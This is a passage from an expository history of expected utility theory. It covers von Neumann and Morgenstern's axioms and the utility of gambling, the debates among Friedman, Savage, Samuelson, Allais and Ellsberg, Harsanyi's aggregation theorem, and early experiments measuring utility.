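They also restricted the theorem to outcomes at a single standard moment, preferably in the near future, to avoid dealing with preferences between different dates (3.3.3). They took probability to mean frequency in long runs of trials, because subjective estimates would not give them the firm numbers they needed. The theorem as they stated it therefore does not cover a bet on an election, which has no long run of trials. They mention in a footnote that one could instead set up axioms for probability and preference together, but they leave this for another occasion.

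### Other people

In section 3.7.3 they repeated that they were considering only one person's utilities, and that nothing follows about comparisons between people. This is because the zero and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary. For the person in the drinks example, the step from coffee to tea is 0.4 on one scale and 20 on another that fits equally well. We can't say whether this step is larger than somebody else's without a common unit, and preferences between lotteries do not provide one.

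More basically, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in 2.1.2 that no satisfactory treatment of rational behaviour existed, and the rest of the chapter explains why a utility function does not provide one. Robinson Crusoe, alone on an island with certain goods and wants, faces an ordinary maximum problem, because he controls everything that matters except things like the weather, which he can handle with probabilities and expected values. Someone who trades with other people cannot treat them like the weather, because what they do depends on what they expect him to do, and he has to form expectations about that in turn. Each participant is trying to maximise something without controlling all the variables, and von Neumann and Morgenstern described the result as "no maximum problem" but a mixture of several conflicting ones (2.2.3).

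Von Neumann and Morgenstern rejected the slogan "the greatest possible good for the greatest possible number" because it asks for the maximum of two quantities at once, and the choice that maximises one does not generally maximise the other. The theorem gives each player in a game a consistent ranking of lotteries, but the player still needs to know which lottery each action amounts to, and this depends on the other players. Most of their book is about that problem.

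### "Have we not shown too much?"

In section 3.7.1, von Neumann and Morgenstern ask whether their axioms contain a hidden assumption about how people regard risk. They had started from plausible statements about preference and derived utilities that combine like expected values. But other economists had questioned the use of expected values, and its legitimacy surely depends on some such assumption. In particular, a person might enjoy or dislike the mere act of taking a chance, and averaging the utilities of the outcomes seems to leave no room for this.

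They answered that, as far as they could see, the axioms were not an attempt to exclude such a feeling. The axiom that comes closest to excluding it is 3:C:b, under which mixing in two steps is the same as mixing once with the combined probabilities. They found even this axiom plausible, unless economists used a much more refined psychology than they then had. They wrote that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as the thing for which calculating with expected values is legitimate. From this they concluded that a "specific utility of gambling" cannot be formulated without contradiction "on this level".

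It seems odd at first that the axioms do not exclude a pleasure in gambling, yet describing one leads to a contradiction. Suppose that a person values the three drinks themselves at 1 for tea, 0.7 for coffee and 0 for milk, and that any real gamble adds a thrill worth 0.1. A 60% chance of tea, with milk otherwise, is then worth 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, the same as coffee. An observer who follows the procedure in the proof will write down 0.6 for coffee, and cannot tell from this one answer that the thrill affected the number.

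By asking more questions, the observer can find a choice that no utility function can reproduce. This person values a 95% chance of tea, with milk otherwise, at 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05, and therefore prefers it to tea for certain. To match that choice, u(tea) would have to be less than 0.95u(tea) + 0.05u(milk). Milk would then have a higher utility than tea, although the person prefers tea. The person also violates 3:C:b if every draw brings its own thrill. A single draw with a 30% chance of tea is worth 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A coin toss for the right to play the 60% gamble gives the same chance of tea but is worth 0.45, because half the time a second draw brings another thrill.

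The axioms therefore allow some attitudes to risk. Any attitude compatible with them becomes part of the utilities of the outcomes, where nobody can separate it from the liking for the outcomes themselves. They do not allow a separate quantity, added to those utilities, that keeps its own value from one gamble to the next. The most natural reading of "on this level" is that, given only preferences, mixtures and these axioms, no quantity can count as a specific utility of gambling.

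The theory has content even though von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility as the thing whose expected value people maximise, because the definition doesn't guarantee that such a thing exists for a given person. The tea drinker with the thrill has no utility function in this sense, and an observer can find that out by asking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made their whole construction conditional on preference and mixing existing and being reproducibly observable (3.5.1). They also wrote in a footnote that Bernoulli's solution to the St Petersburg problem amounts to defining utility as the logarithm of a person's possessions, although Bernoulli himself had meant a benefit that people receive.

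### Theories with a utility of gambling

Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) note in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* that von Neumann and Morgenstern, in the appendix they added in 1947, suggested giving up axiom 3:C:b. A person could then enjoy a two-stage gamble more, or less, than a single draw with the same overall chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped that someone would work out such a theory, but expected the mathematics to be hard. Modern textbooks rule out such a theory by making the axiom part of the definition of a lottery.

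Economists and psychologists kept mentioning the utility of gambling but produced very little theory about it. In 1959 Royden, Suppes and Walsh, in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, described an experiment meant to measure it for an individual and then predict that person's later choices. Fishburn, in *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling* (1980), modified the axioms so that one utility function ranks sure things against each other and gambles against each other, with an extra term for comparing a gamble with a sure thing. By 2004 Diecidue and colleagues had found only three papers that gave axioms for the utility of gambling.

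Part of the difficulty is that a theory can fit any set of choices, even intransitive ones, if it lets the pleasure or displeasure of gambling depend on both the gamble and the sure outcome it is compared with. Diecidue and colleagues therefore used a narrower model, which values a sure outcome x at v(x) and a gamble at the expected value of a different function u. Choices among gambles then follow expected utility exactly, and the difference between u and v is the utility of gambling.

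They proved that this model almost unavoidably violates stochastic dominance, the requirement that replacing an outcome in a gamble with a better one makes the gamble better. If outcome y is better than outcome x, then a gamble that gives y with probability p and x otherwise must be better than x for certain, however small p is. The gamble's value is pu(y) + (1 − p)u(x), which approaches u(x) as p shrinks, so u(x) cannot be less than v(x), the value of x for certain. The same reasoning with an outcome worse than x shows that u(x) cannot be more than v(x), so the two are equal and the utility of gambling is zero. The best and worst outcomes need separate treatment, but u and v can be set equal there without changing any preference. Stochastic dominance therefore holds in the model only if the person is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

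For example, some roulette players bet the same stake X on odd and on even at once. They break even unless the ball lands on zero, when they lose 2X, so they can lose money but never win any. If v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1, the bet is worth 1 − 2X/37 and not playing is worth 0, so the player prefers to bet if the stake is small enough.

Diecidue and colleagues speculate that von Neumann and Morgenstern had something like this in mind when they wrote of a contradiction. The guess is reasonable, and the example with the 95% chance of tea works in the same way. But the conflict is with stochastic dominance, not with logic. The 2004 model is consistent and has its own axioms, so anyone willing to accept violations of stochastic dominance can formulate a utility of gambling. The proof also assumes that the thrill is present in full as soon as there is any risk at all. It does not cover a thrill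 that fades away as the risk shrinks. With such a thrill, though, choices among the gambles themselves would no longer follow expected utility, unless the utilities of the outcomes could account for it.

Violating stochastic dominance is not always a sign of irrationality either. A sure gain may be available at once while a gamble requires a contract, and a person can reasonably count that against the gamble. Where the dominance is obvious, Diecidue and colleagues expect people to choose the better option. These people may still prefer the sure gain to a second gamble, and the second gamble to the one that dominates the sure gain. Their preferences then satisfy stochastic dominance but violate transitivity.

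The economist John Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, complained that people often misread the utility functions in the theorem. He thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had made it "very clear" that their theory disregards the utility of the act of gambling, but that readers had paid too little attention to this. A utility function that leaves out the pleasure of gambling can describe only how a person values the outcomes. However, section 3.7.1 is less clear than Harsanyi claimed. Disregarding a pleasure means restricting the theory to people who do not have it, or setting it aside when they do. But the section can also be read as allowing the utility numbers to include some of that pleasure, in which case they do not describe the outcomes alone.

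### Heat, force and mass

The book's comparisons with physics give utility a more ambitious role than the bookkeeping device these reservations alone might suggest. Some economists had complained that utility and preference are mere verbal definitions without observable consequences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in 2.1.1 that force, mass and charge are also merely definitions in their immediate form. Such concepts come under empirical control through the theories that physicists build on them, "and in no other way". Utility likewise stops being a tautology once economists use it in a theory whose results they can compare with experience.

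Von Neumann and Morgenstern's favourite example was heat. Its study began with the sensation that one body is warmer than another, without any way to say by how much. Nobody could have foreseen that heat would need two numbers. One is the quantity of heat, which adds up and is connected with mechanical energy. The other is temperature, which does not add up in any direct sense and got its scale from the similar behaviour of different gases. Exact measurements of both came only after the mathematical theory (1.2.2). From this history they concluded that one should be very careful about declaring any concept unmeasurable (3.2.2).

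They also thought that a scale can improve as a science develops (3.4.6). When people could say only that one thing was warmer than another, any numbers in the right order would do for temperature. Gas thermometers fixed everything except the zero and the unit, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero. In their account, utility was at the first stage in the work of Pareto's successors, and lotteries brought it to the second. They did not claim to have found a true zero for utility or predict that anyone would.

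Von Neumann and Morgenstern regarded preference as real, but they gave weaker support to reading utility as a real quantity that measures the strength of a preference. They described preference in section 3.1.2 as an "immediate sensation", comparable to the sensation of heat, that needs no further analysis. They also called the choice between coffee and an even chance of tea or milk a "plausible base" for estimating that one preference exceeds another. But they denied having assumed that preferences come in comparable strengths (3.4.1), and they rejected Pareto's proposal to ask people directly whether two steps in utility are equal, because they did not think reproducible observations could settle the answer.

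Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes the older approach that von Neumann and Morgenstern were avoiding, which he calls Bernoullian. One first asks a person which amount lies midway in strength of preference between $0 and $100. If the answer is $40, then $40 gets a utility halfway between those of $0 and $100, and one calculates expected utilities only afterwards. In the 1944 theory, the amount with the halfway utility is the one the person considers exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. That might be $40, but it might also be $30, because the axioms don't require the two methods to agree.

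Temperature gained its standing as a quantity because thermometers filled with different gases gave readings that agreed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had only one way to measure utility, choices between lotteries, and they had rejected the obvious candidate for a second. Their text therefore supports treating utility as a quantity still being developed, defined by its role in a theory, to which other theories may later give more content. It does not support the claim that they had measured an amount of satisfaction inside a person. A footnote to 3.4.3 allows that utility might later be separated into several quantities, as heat was. They wrote that such separations were often decisive in physics and that nobody could foresee how many lay ahead in economics. An obvious separation, which they did not name, would be between liking an outcome and liking a risk.

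They acknowledged that they had little evidence. Newton's mechanics rested on millennia of astronomical observation, culminating in Tycho Brahe's work, but economics had nothing comparable (1.2.4). Their book used only "commonplace experience" of human behaviour. Nine years later, in the *Preface to Third Edition* (1953), they reported that the theory of utility had developed considerably, both experimentally and theoretically.

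Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, re-examined the passages on utility in all three editions, partly because "misleading statements about the theory continue to appear". By then Morgenstern had added a restriction. In *Some Reflections on Utility*, published in 1979, two years after his death, he called the theory an approximation to a much richer reality and wrote that its axioms were meant for probabilities people have some intuition about, such as one half or one quarter, and not for comparing tiny ones such as 1% and 0.1%. The 1944 axioms, however, apply to every probability between 0 and 1, and he and von Neumann had defended continuity by appealing to chances as small as one likes.

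## How economists came to accept expected utility, 1947–1957

Few economists thought expected utility was useful when von Neumann and Morgenstern published their proof in 1947. Ten years later most treated it as the standard theory of choice under risk. Friedman accepted it because he wanted a model that predicted what people buy, while Marschak, Samuelson and eventually Savage accepted it because they thought the axioms were rules a reasonable person would want to follow.

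### Insurance, lottery tickets and the billiard player

Many people buy both fire insurance and lottery tickets, although on average they lose money on each. If every extra dollar brings less utility than the one before, as Bernoulli supposed, a person who maximises expected utility will turn down even a fair gamble, and so will never buy a lottery ticket. The English economist Alfred Marshall had concluded that people do not maximise utility when they face risks. As Starmer (2004) recounts in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, Friedman and Savage instead kept the assumption that people maximise utility in their 1948 reply, and dropped the assumption that each extra dollar always brings less utility than the last.

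Friedman and Savage's curve of utility against income flattens at low incomes, steepens in the middle and flattens again at the top. Suppose a person near the first bend has a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10,000 in a fire and can insure against it for $150. The same person can also pay $150 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $100,000. Each purchase costs $50 more than it pays out on average. Let $150 be worth 1.5 units of utility at the person's present income. Losing $10,000 would lower utility by 200 units, twice what that rate implies, because the curve is steeper at lower incomes. Winning $100,000 would raise it by 2,500 units, two and a half times what that rate implies, because the curve steepens at higher incomes. Paying for either purchase lowers utility by 1.5 units, but the insurance removes an expected loss of 2 units and the ticket brings an expected gain of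 2.5, so the person buys both.

Friedman and Savage added the flat stretch at the top because lotteries usually offer several large prizes, and a curve that kept steepening would imply that people prefer a single enormous one. They suggested that the steep middle stretch covers incomes at which more money would lift a family into a higher social class. The economist Harry Markowitz pointed out in 1952 that, according to the curve, people in the middle of that stretch should be eager to stake much of their income on a coin toss, but few are. Samuelson also disliked the curve. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), he remarked that "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal".

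Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. They answered that, for a certain class of decisions, people behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities and knew the odds. They did not claim that people actually make these calculations, and thought it unclear how one could even test such a claim. In their view, only the accuracy of the hypothesis's predictions counts for or against it.

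They illustrated this with an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the mathematical formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates at lightning speed, though nobody believes he does any of this. Friedman used the example again in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, where he explained that the predictions can still be trusted because a player who did not reach much the same results as the formulas would not be an expert. Similarly, he argued that firms that come nowhere near maximising profit tend to go out of business.

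This explanation relies on selection. We call people experts at billiards because their shots go in, so the formulas are bound to describe experts fairly well. People who buy insurance have not passed a comparable test, and someone can buy the wrong policy every year without anyone noticing. The as-if defence shows that a model can predict well without describing how people choose, but it gives little reason to expect that expected utility will. It also covers only the conditions under which the model has already succeeded. With heavier balls, a player who used the formulas could adjust at once, but one who had learned by practice might miss shots for a week.

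### The axioms as rules for a reasonable person

Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, gave the theory a different purpose, which was to set a standard for rational choice. He added a form of independence to three other postulates of rational choice, and defined utility as the quantity whose expectation "the rational man" maximises. He compared such postulates to the rules of logic. People often reason badly without refuting logic, and a person who violates a postulate may likewise only be making a mistake.

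In a paper for a statistics symposium at Berkeley, Marschak asked why statisticians and businessmen "should" maximise what he called moral expectation, an old name for expected utility. He treated maximising it as a precept, and noted that the precept gives consistent advice only if all the utility functions one might use for a person are linear transforms of each other, which is the uniqueness part of the theorem. Otherwise, two of them could recommend different strategies.

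The economist William Baumol objected as an ordinalist, someone who holds that only the order of utilities is meaningful. A change that preserves the order can turn a utility curve that flattens into one that steepens. The same person would then avoid gambles on one curve and seek them on the other, just as the three sets of numbers for the drinks implied different choices about a coin toss. Friedman eventually answered that there are two functions. One ranks sure things, and any order-preserving change to it leaves the ranking the same. The other is used to derive choices between lotteries, and only positive affine transformations of it leave those choices the same. Friedman and Savage had at first taken the two functions to be the same. After the exchange with Baumol, Friedman regarded the function for lotteries as only a tool for prediction.

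Samuelson was a more determined critic. Between mid-April and early May 1950 he wrote three papers against the axioms, as Moscati (2016) describes in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*. The independence axiom seemed arbitrary to him. In ordinary consumption, the value of one good depends on which others come with it. For example, a person may prefer butter to jam when there is bread, but jam to butter when there is none. He asked why the value of one prize in a lottery should not also depend on the other prizes.

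By 1952 Samuelson had an answer, thanks to his correspondence with Savage. Bread changes the value of butter because people eat them together, but people never receive two prizes from the same draw, so one prize cannot change the value of another. Lenfant, in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, traces Samuelson's change of mind to Savage's reformulation of the independence axiom as the sure-thing principle.

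The argument is strong, but it assumes that the description of each prize includes everything the person cares about. Getting nothing after a near-certain chance of a fortune may feel worse than getting nothing after a long shot. A defender can count the disappointment as part of the outcome, so that the two cases are different prizes and the choices no longer violate the independence axiom. But if observers may always redescribe the outcomes after seeing the choices, no choice could violate the axiom, and it would no longer predict anything.

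Moscati finds that Savage also revised his own reasons for supporting expected utility as he persuaded Samuelson in the letters. In 1948 he and Friedman had argued from the success of the model's predictions. In a second joint paper, in 1952, they also argued from the appeal of the axioms. They had little direct evidence about choices under risk, so they proposed that the plausibility of the axioms was indirect evidence. They argued that a reader who reflects on the independence axiom will find it a principle "he would not deliberately violate", to adapt their wording, and that this is some reason to suppose that people tend to avoid flagrant violations.

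Starmer objects that this moves from a judgement about how people ought to choose to a claim about how they do choose. To connect the two, Friedman and Savage needed the further premise that people rarely act against principles they accept. A theory of how the mind makes decisions could support that premise, but an as-if model is supposed to do without such theories. The premise could instead be a generalisation about behaviour, but then experiments count against it. In a study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of one group preferred a programme that would save 200 of 600 lives for certain to a gamble with the same average number saved. Only 22% of another group preferred the same certain result when it was described as 400 deaths. Hardly anyone would defend choosing differently because of the wording. Starmer allows that market competition might push behaviour towards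 the axioms, as Friedman thought it pushes firms towards profit, but finds that Friedman and Savage did not make that argument and that it would need its own evidence.

### Paris, 1952

The French economist Maurice Allais, who rejected the American theory of expected utility, organised a conference on risk in Paris in 1952. The Americans defended the theory together, but for different reasons. Savage and Samuelson thought it described how a reasonable person should choose, while Friedman thought it predicted behaviour well.

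Like Bernoulli, Allais believed that people get a measurable psychological satisfaction from each sure outcome. He argued that people facing a gamble may reasonably consider how widely these satisfactions are spread as well as their average. A cautious person might accept a lower average to avoid a small chance of disaster. Allais also presented pairs of gambles on which many people, including Savage, violate independence.

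According to *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987), Allais and Savage disagreed about whether the independence axiom is a requirement of rationality. Counting choices could not settle this, since both could agree on every fact about what people choose. Each violation is evidence against independence if the axiom is a prediction, but if it is a rule, a violation may show only that somebody broke it. Savage looked again at his own answers, decided that one of them had been an error and corrected it. Allais thought that the original answers were reasonable and that the axiom was at fault.

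Allais and the Americans also meant different things by utility. For Allais it was a psychological quantity that one could in principle measure without using gambles, so it was an open question whether only its average mattered. For the Americans it was the index that the theorem constructs, which already reflects any dislike of spread that the axioms allow. Subtracting a further amount for risk therefore counts that dislike twice if the utility is the American index, but not if it is Allais's quantity.

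### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and thought of them as frequencies, so their theory did not cover elections or most business decisions. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

His theory has states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and consequences, which are what the person cares about. An act assigns a consequence to each state. For instance, betting €100 on the Green candidate is an act that pays if Green wins and costs money otherwise. The person has preferences between acts, and the description includes no probabilities.

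The sure-thing principle replaces independence. If two acts have the same consequences unless some event happens, the choice between them should depend only on their consequences if it does. Savage gave the example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property shortly before an election. If he would buy knowing that the Democrat would win, and would also buy knowing that the Republican would win, he should buy without waiting for the result.

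To find out which of two events a person considers more probable, Savage compares bets on them with the same prize. Someone who would rather have €100 if Green wins than €100 if a coin lands heads considers a Green victory more probable than heads. This method works only if the answer doesn't depend on the prize, so Savage made that an axiom. Another axiom guarantees that the person can divide the states as finely as needed, for example by tossing a coin many times. Suppose the person regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses as equally probable, would rather bet on Green than on any 614 of them, and would rather bet on any 615 of them than on Green. The person's probability of a Green victory is then between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.6. More tosses would narrow the range.

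Once every event has a probability, each act with finitely many consequences amounts to a lottery, and the argument for utility is much the same as in the earlier theorem. Savage proved that a person who satisfies his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability for each event and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformations.

The probability in Savage's theorem is unique only if the utility of a consequence is the same in every state. Suppose that a person's bets give Green a probability of 0.6. The same preferences fit a person who considers the two candidates equally likely to win, but for whom money is worth one and a half times as much under a Green government. The expected value of a prize on Green is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and that of the same prize on the opponent is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The ratio is three to two, as it is for 0.6 and 0.4,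 so both descriptions rank every act in the same way. The mathematician Robert Aumann raised a difficulty of this kind in a letter to Savage in 1971. Much like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem proves that certain numbers fit a person's preferences. Treating his probabilities as the person's degrees of confidence requires a further assumption.

Savage's main purpose was normative. He wanted "to discuss the implications of reasoning for the making of decisions". He called the theory "crude and shallow" as a prediction of what people do, but useful in suitably limited domains. He expected people to use the axioms to check their decisions for consistency, as he had done with his own answers to Allais. To do this, they only have to notice that two choices conflict and change one of them, without multiplying utilities by probabilities.

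Economists adopted the theory so quickly that Savage hardly had to defend it, according to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg paradox, and the debate on subjective probabilities*.

### The new index and the old satisfaction

Many economists remained uneasy because utility seemed to have become measurable again, half a century after Pareto had shown that they could do without measuring it. Daniel Ellsberg's 1954 article, *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"*, distinguished two meanings of the term. For economists such as Marshall, utility was a quantity of satisfaction that people could compare by introspection and that existed with or without risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained their numbers from choices between lotteries. Ellsberg argued that these are different operations, and Lenfant quotes him as saying that a "thing" is "what is measured by a particular operation".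 Ellsberg also argued that nothing in the axioms makes the two results agree, and that using one name for both had caused most of the confusion.

In the old sense of utility, a curve that flattens means that a rich person gets less satisfaction from another hundred dollars than a poor person would in the same circumstances. In the new sense, it means that the person turns down fair bets. Someone who gets the same satisfaction from every hundred dollars might still turn down fair bets because they dislike risk, so their old curve would be straight and their new one would bend. Economists could therefore learn from insurance sales that the new curve bends, but not whether extra money brings less satisfaction as people get richer.

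Baumol reached a similar view in his 1958 article *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal*. He now accepted that the index is cardinal in the mathematical sense, because only its zero and unit are arbitrary. But its purpose, like that of an ordinal index, is to predict rankings. One can use a person's answers about a few lotteries to calculate how they will rank many others, and for this the index need not measure the intensity of anything. A textbook could therefore use cardinal utility for lotteries and ordinal utility for ordinary shopping without contradiction.

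In *Games and decisions* (1957), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned such warnings into a list of fallacies. The book came out of a research project at Columbia University and, according to *This Week's Citation Classic*, was the basic primer in its subject for at least two decades. The fallacies are easiest to see with the drinks example, in which tea has utility 1, coffee 0.6 and milk 0.

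The first mistake is to believe that a person prefers one lottery to another because its utility is higher. For example, a person prefers coffee to an even chance of tea or milk, and coffee has utility 0.6 while the lottery has utility 0.5. But the observer arrived at 0.6 by asking about preferences of this kind and choosing numbers to fit the answers, so using those numbers to explain the preference is circular.

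Luce and Raiffa were right that the theorem does not show that someone prefers an option because its expected utility is higher. That explanation can still be true, as it is for the drinks machine that calculates expected utilities, though not for the one with the table. Economists in the 1950s had no way of finding out which machine a consumer resembled.

Another fallacy is to prefer one of two lotteries with equal expected utility because its utility varies less. Coffee for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of milk both have expected utility 0.6. Only the lottery's utility varies, but the person is indifferent between the two, and coffee was assigned a utility of 0.6 because of that indifference.

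Luce and Raiffa also denied that a larger difference in utility implies a stronger preference. Here they were stricter than von Neumann and Morgenstern, who had allowed that inference for the drinks. Both pairs warned against comparing one person's differences in utility with another's.

### Harsanyi's theorem and utilitarianism

Some economists did want the index to mean more. In 1953 Harsanyi proposed that a moral judgement is the preference a person would have if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. In 1955 he published a theorem that does without this imagined lottery. Greaves sets out its three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first is that each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility axioms. The second is that an overall ranking, which can be read as society's preferences or as a ranking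 from worse to better, satisfies them too. The third, the Pareto condition, is that if a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the overall ranking maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

For the proof, we can describe each lottery by a list of the expected utilities it gives each person. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by unanimity they are equally good overall. The overall utility W therefore depends only on the list. Since everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, mixing two lotteries half and half gives each person the average of their two expected utilities. The overall ranking satisfies the axioms too, so the mixture's W is the average of the two lotteries'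 values of W. A function that turns averages of lists into averages of values is a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights are positive because making one person better off, and nobody worse off, is an improvement.

Harsanyi believed he had given a new foundation to utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Samuelson later called his results "the resurrection for ethics of additive hedonism". The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disagreed. He accepted the mathematics but called the theorem "primarily a representation theorem", because it adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities rather than the well-being that concerns utilitarians.

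An observer who meets all of Harsanyi's conditions can rank two policies in the opposite order from a utilitarian. Suppose that well-being is a definite quantity, and that two people are cautious about it, so that each ranks lotteries by the expected square root of their own well-being. One policy gives them well-being of 64 and 36, and another gives them 121 and 0. Total well-being is 100 under the first policy and 121 under the second, so a utilitarian chooses the second. With equal weights, the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is 8 + 6 = 14 for the first and 11 + 0 = 11 for the second, so the observer chooses the first.

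Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) developed Sen's criticism and added one about the sum itself. The axioms concern preferences, and expected utility is only one way of representing them. We could equally well represent each person's preferences by the exponential of expected utility, as with the geometric mean for the drinks. The overall ranking would stay the same, but we would no longer get it by adding up the numbers assigned to each person. Weymark concluded that "no significance should be attached to the linearity or non-linearity" of the social function.

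Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being was a definite quantity before decision theory. Greaves argues that utilitarians had no settled way of saying that one improvement in a life was twice as large as another, so their word "well-being" did not pick out one scale among several. Harsanyi could then use lotteries to settle the word's meaning and ask whether utilitarianism in that sense is true. On this view the dispute is largely about words, and we would have to drop the first assumption in the square-root example, that the 64 and the 36 measure something independently of how the two people rank lotteries.

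Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to meet Sen on his own ground. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, and who has an independent measure of it. They then assume that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. The extended ranking has a utility function that must agree with total well-being on sure outcomes, so it is some increasing function f of the total. By Harsanyi's theorem it is also a weighted sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, each of which is an increasing function of that person's well-being. So we have

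f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂) + … + fₙ(wₙ),

where the weights are included in the functions on the right. If people's levels of well-being can vary independently enough, this equation holds only when all the functions are straight lines with the same slope. Each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is then a measure of their well-being after all. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must maximise a weighted sum of well-being, although the weights need not be equal.

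The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about extending the ranking. In the example with square roots, no function f of total well-being equals a weighted sum of the two square roots, so the utilitarian cannot extend the ranking as required and must either override unanimous preferences between some lotteries or give up expected utility for society. A critic who thinks people may reasonably be cautious about their own well-being will say this is the problem Sen described. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen's criticism, not to have established utilitarianism.

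### Did economists think they had discovered a law?

Economists accepted the theory rapidly, but their publications of the 1950s mostly suggest that they did not mistake a mathematical representation for a discovery about the mind. Robert Strotz wrote in 1953 that "measurement is always invented and never discovered", and Armen Alchian wrote in the same year that merely to call something measurable "is to say nothing". According to Herfeld, in *What We Learn and Do Not Learn from Ivan Moscati's Historical Account*, the view that emerged from these debates was that assigning utility numbers is partly a matter of convention and is justified only if the numbers predict choices.

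In *Psychological Probabilities*, a note for the RAND Corporation, Savage insisted that the theory "must stand or fall on its experimental test". He added that von Neumann often called its psychological assumptions naive, so one had to expect it to fail in many contexts. Savage was talking about the theory as a hypothesis with a limited range rather than as a law.

The strongest believers in utility as a real psychological quantity were among the theory's opponents. Allais thought satisfaction was measurable and that the Americans had ignored how people respond to its spread across possible outcomes. Among the defenders, Friedman used the theory to predict choices and explicitly declined to say how people make them. Marschak, Samuelson and Savage used it to say how people should choose, though Savage also allowed it a modest predictive use. Ellsberg, and Baumol in his later work, clarified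 what the utility index meant. None of them needed to claim that consumers calculate expected utilities, and Friedman and Savage had denied claiming this.

The charge is fairer when it concerns the axioms. Friedman and Savage did treat the appeal of a norm as evidence about behaviour, and Starmer finds the same habit in later economics. When experiments found violations of independence, economists built new theories to accommodate them. They paid much less attention to violations of principles they found more compelling, and criticised theories that predicted such violations, even when experiments had confirmed the predictions. Starmer thinks this commitment to compelling principles may be healthy for a science, as long as nobody mistakes it for evidence.

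Careless wording did more than any argument to spread the process claim, that people choose by consulting a utility scale. *A Survey of Bernoullian Utilities and Applications* (Adams, 1954) came from the same Columbia project as Luce and Raiffa's book. It begins with an informal description of individuals who have a utility scale, use it to rank the alternatives and choose the highest. A few pages later, Adams defines a utility function as numbers that reflect a person's preferences, and reports that some economists would rather discard it because it adds no information to those preferences. A student who remembers only the first description, in which the scale guides choices rather than recording preferences, has learned the fallacy that Luce and Raiffa list first.

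The ambiguity persists in lecture slides by the economist Eric Maskin, which introduce the von Neumann–Morgenstern model with the phrase "choices made according to expected utility (EU) maximization" and describe its justification as axiomatic. A reader can take the phrase as a fact about how people choose, an instruction, or shorthand for the existence of a representation. In *From Wald to Savage*, Giocoli observes that economists now define a rational agent as one who maximises subjective expected utility and revises beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, but considers it far from obvious how, when and why they came to accept this definition.

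Philosophers have drawn the missing distinction more explicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* separates the view that we can describe people as maximising expected utility from the bolder view that this description fits because they really have the corresponding degrees of belief and desire.

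## Tests on people, from the gambles of the 1950s to recordings of neurons

Researchers need different experiments to test whether a utility function represents someone's choices and to find out how that person chooses. To test the representation, they offer people gambles and check whether their choices satisfy the axioms. Systematic violations refute the representation for those people and those outcomes, but choices that satisfy the axioms don't show how people made them, as with the three drinks machines. To study the process, researchers have to observe what people do before they choose, or what happens in the brain while they are choosing.

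### Poker dice at Harvard

In 1951, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and his student Philip Nogee published the first measurement of utility from real gambles. Mosteller had worked with Friedman and Savage during the war, and both advised him on the project, according to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard took part between February and May 1949. Each man got a dollar to gamble with at the start of a session.

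The experimenters showed a hand of poker dice, such as a pair of sixes. Players knew the odds and could either pass or stake five cents on beating the hand with one roll of five dice. The prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and the chance of winning ranged from about two in three to about one in a hundred.

Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of passing at 0 and the utility of losing five cents at −1. If a player is indifferent between passing and a bet that wins M with probability p, then

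0 = p·u(M) − (1 − p), so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

If a player with a one in six chance of winning is indifferent when the prize is 30 cents, then 30 cents has utility 5. A player who valued money in proportion to its amount would be indifferent at 25 cents. Mosteller and Nogee found seven such points for each player and joined them with straight lines.

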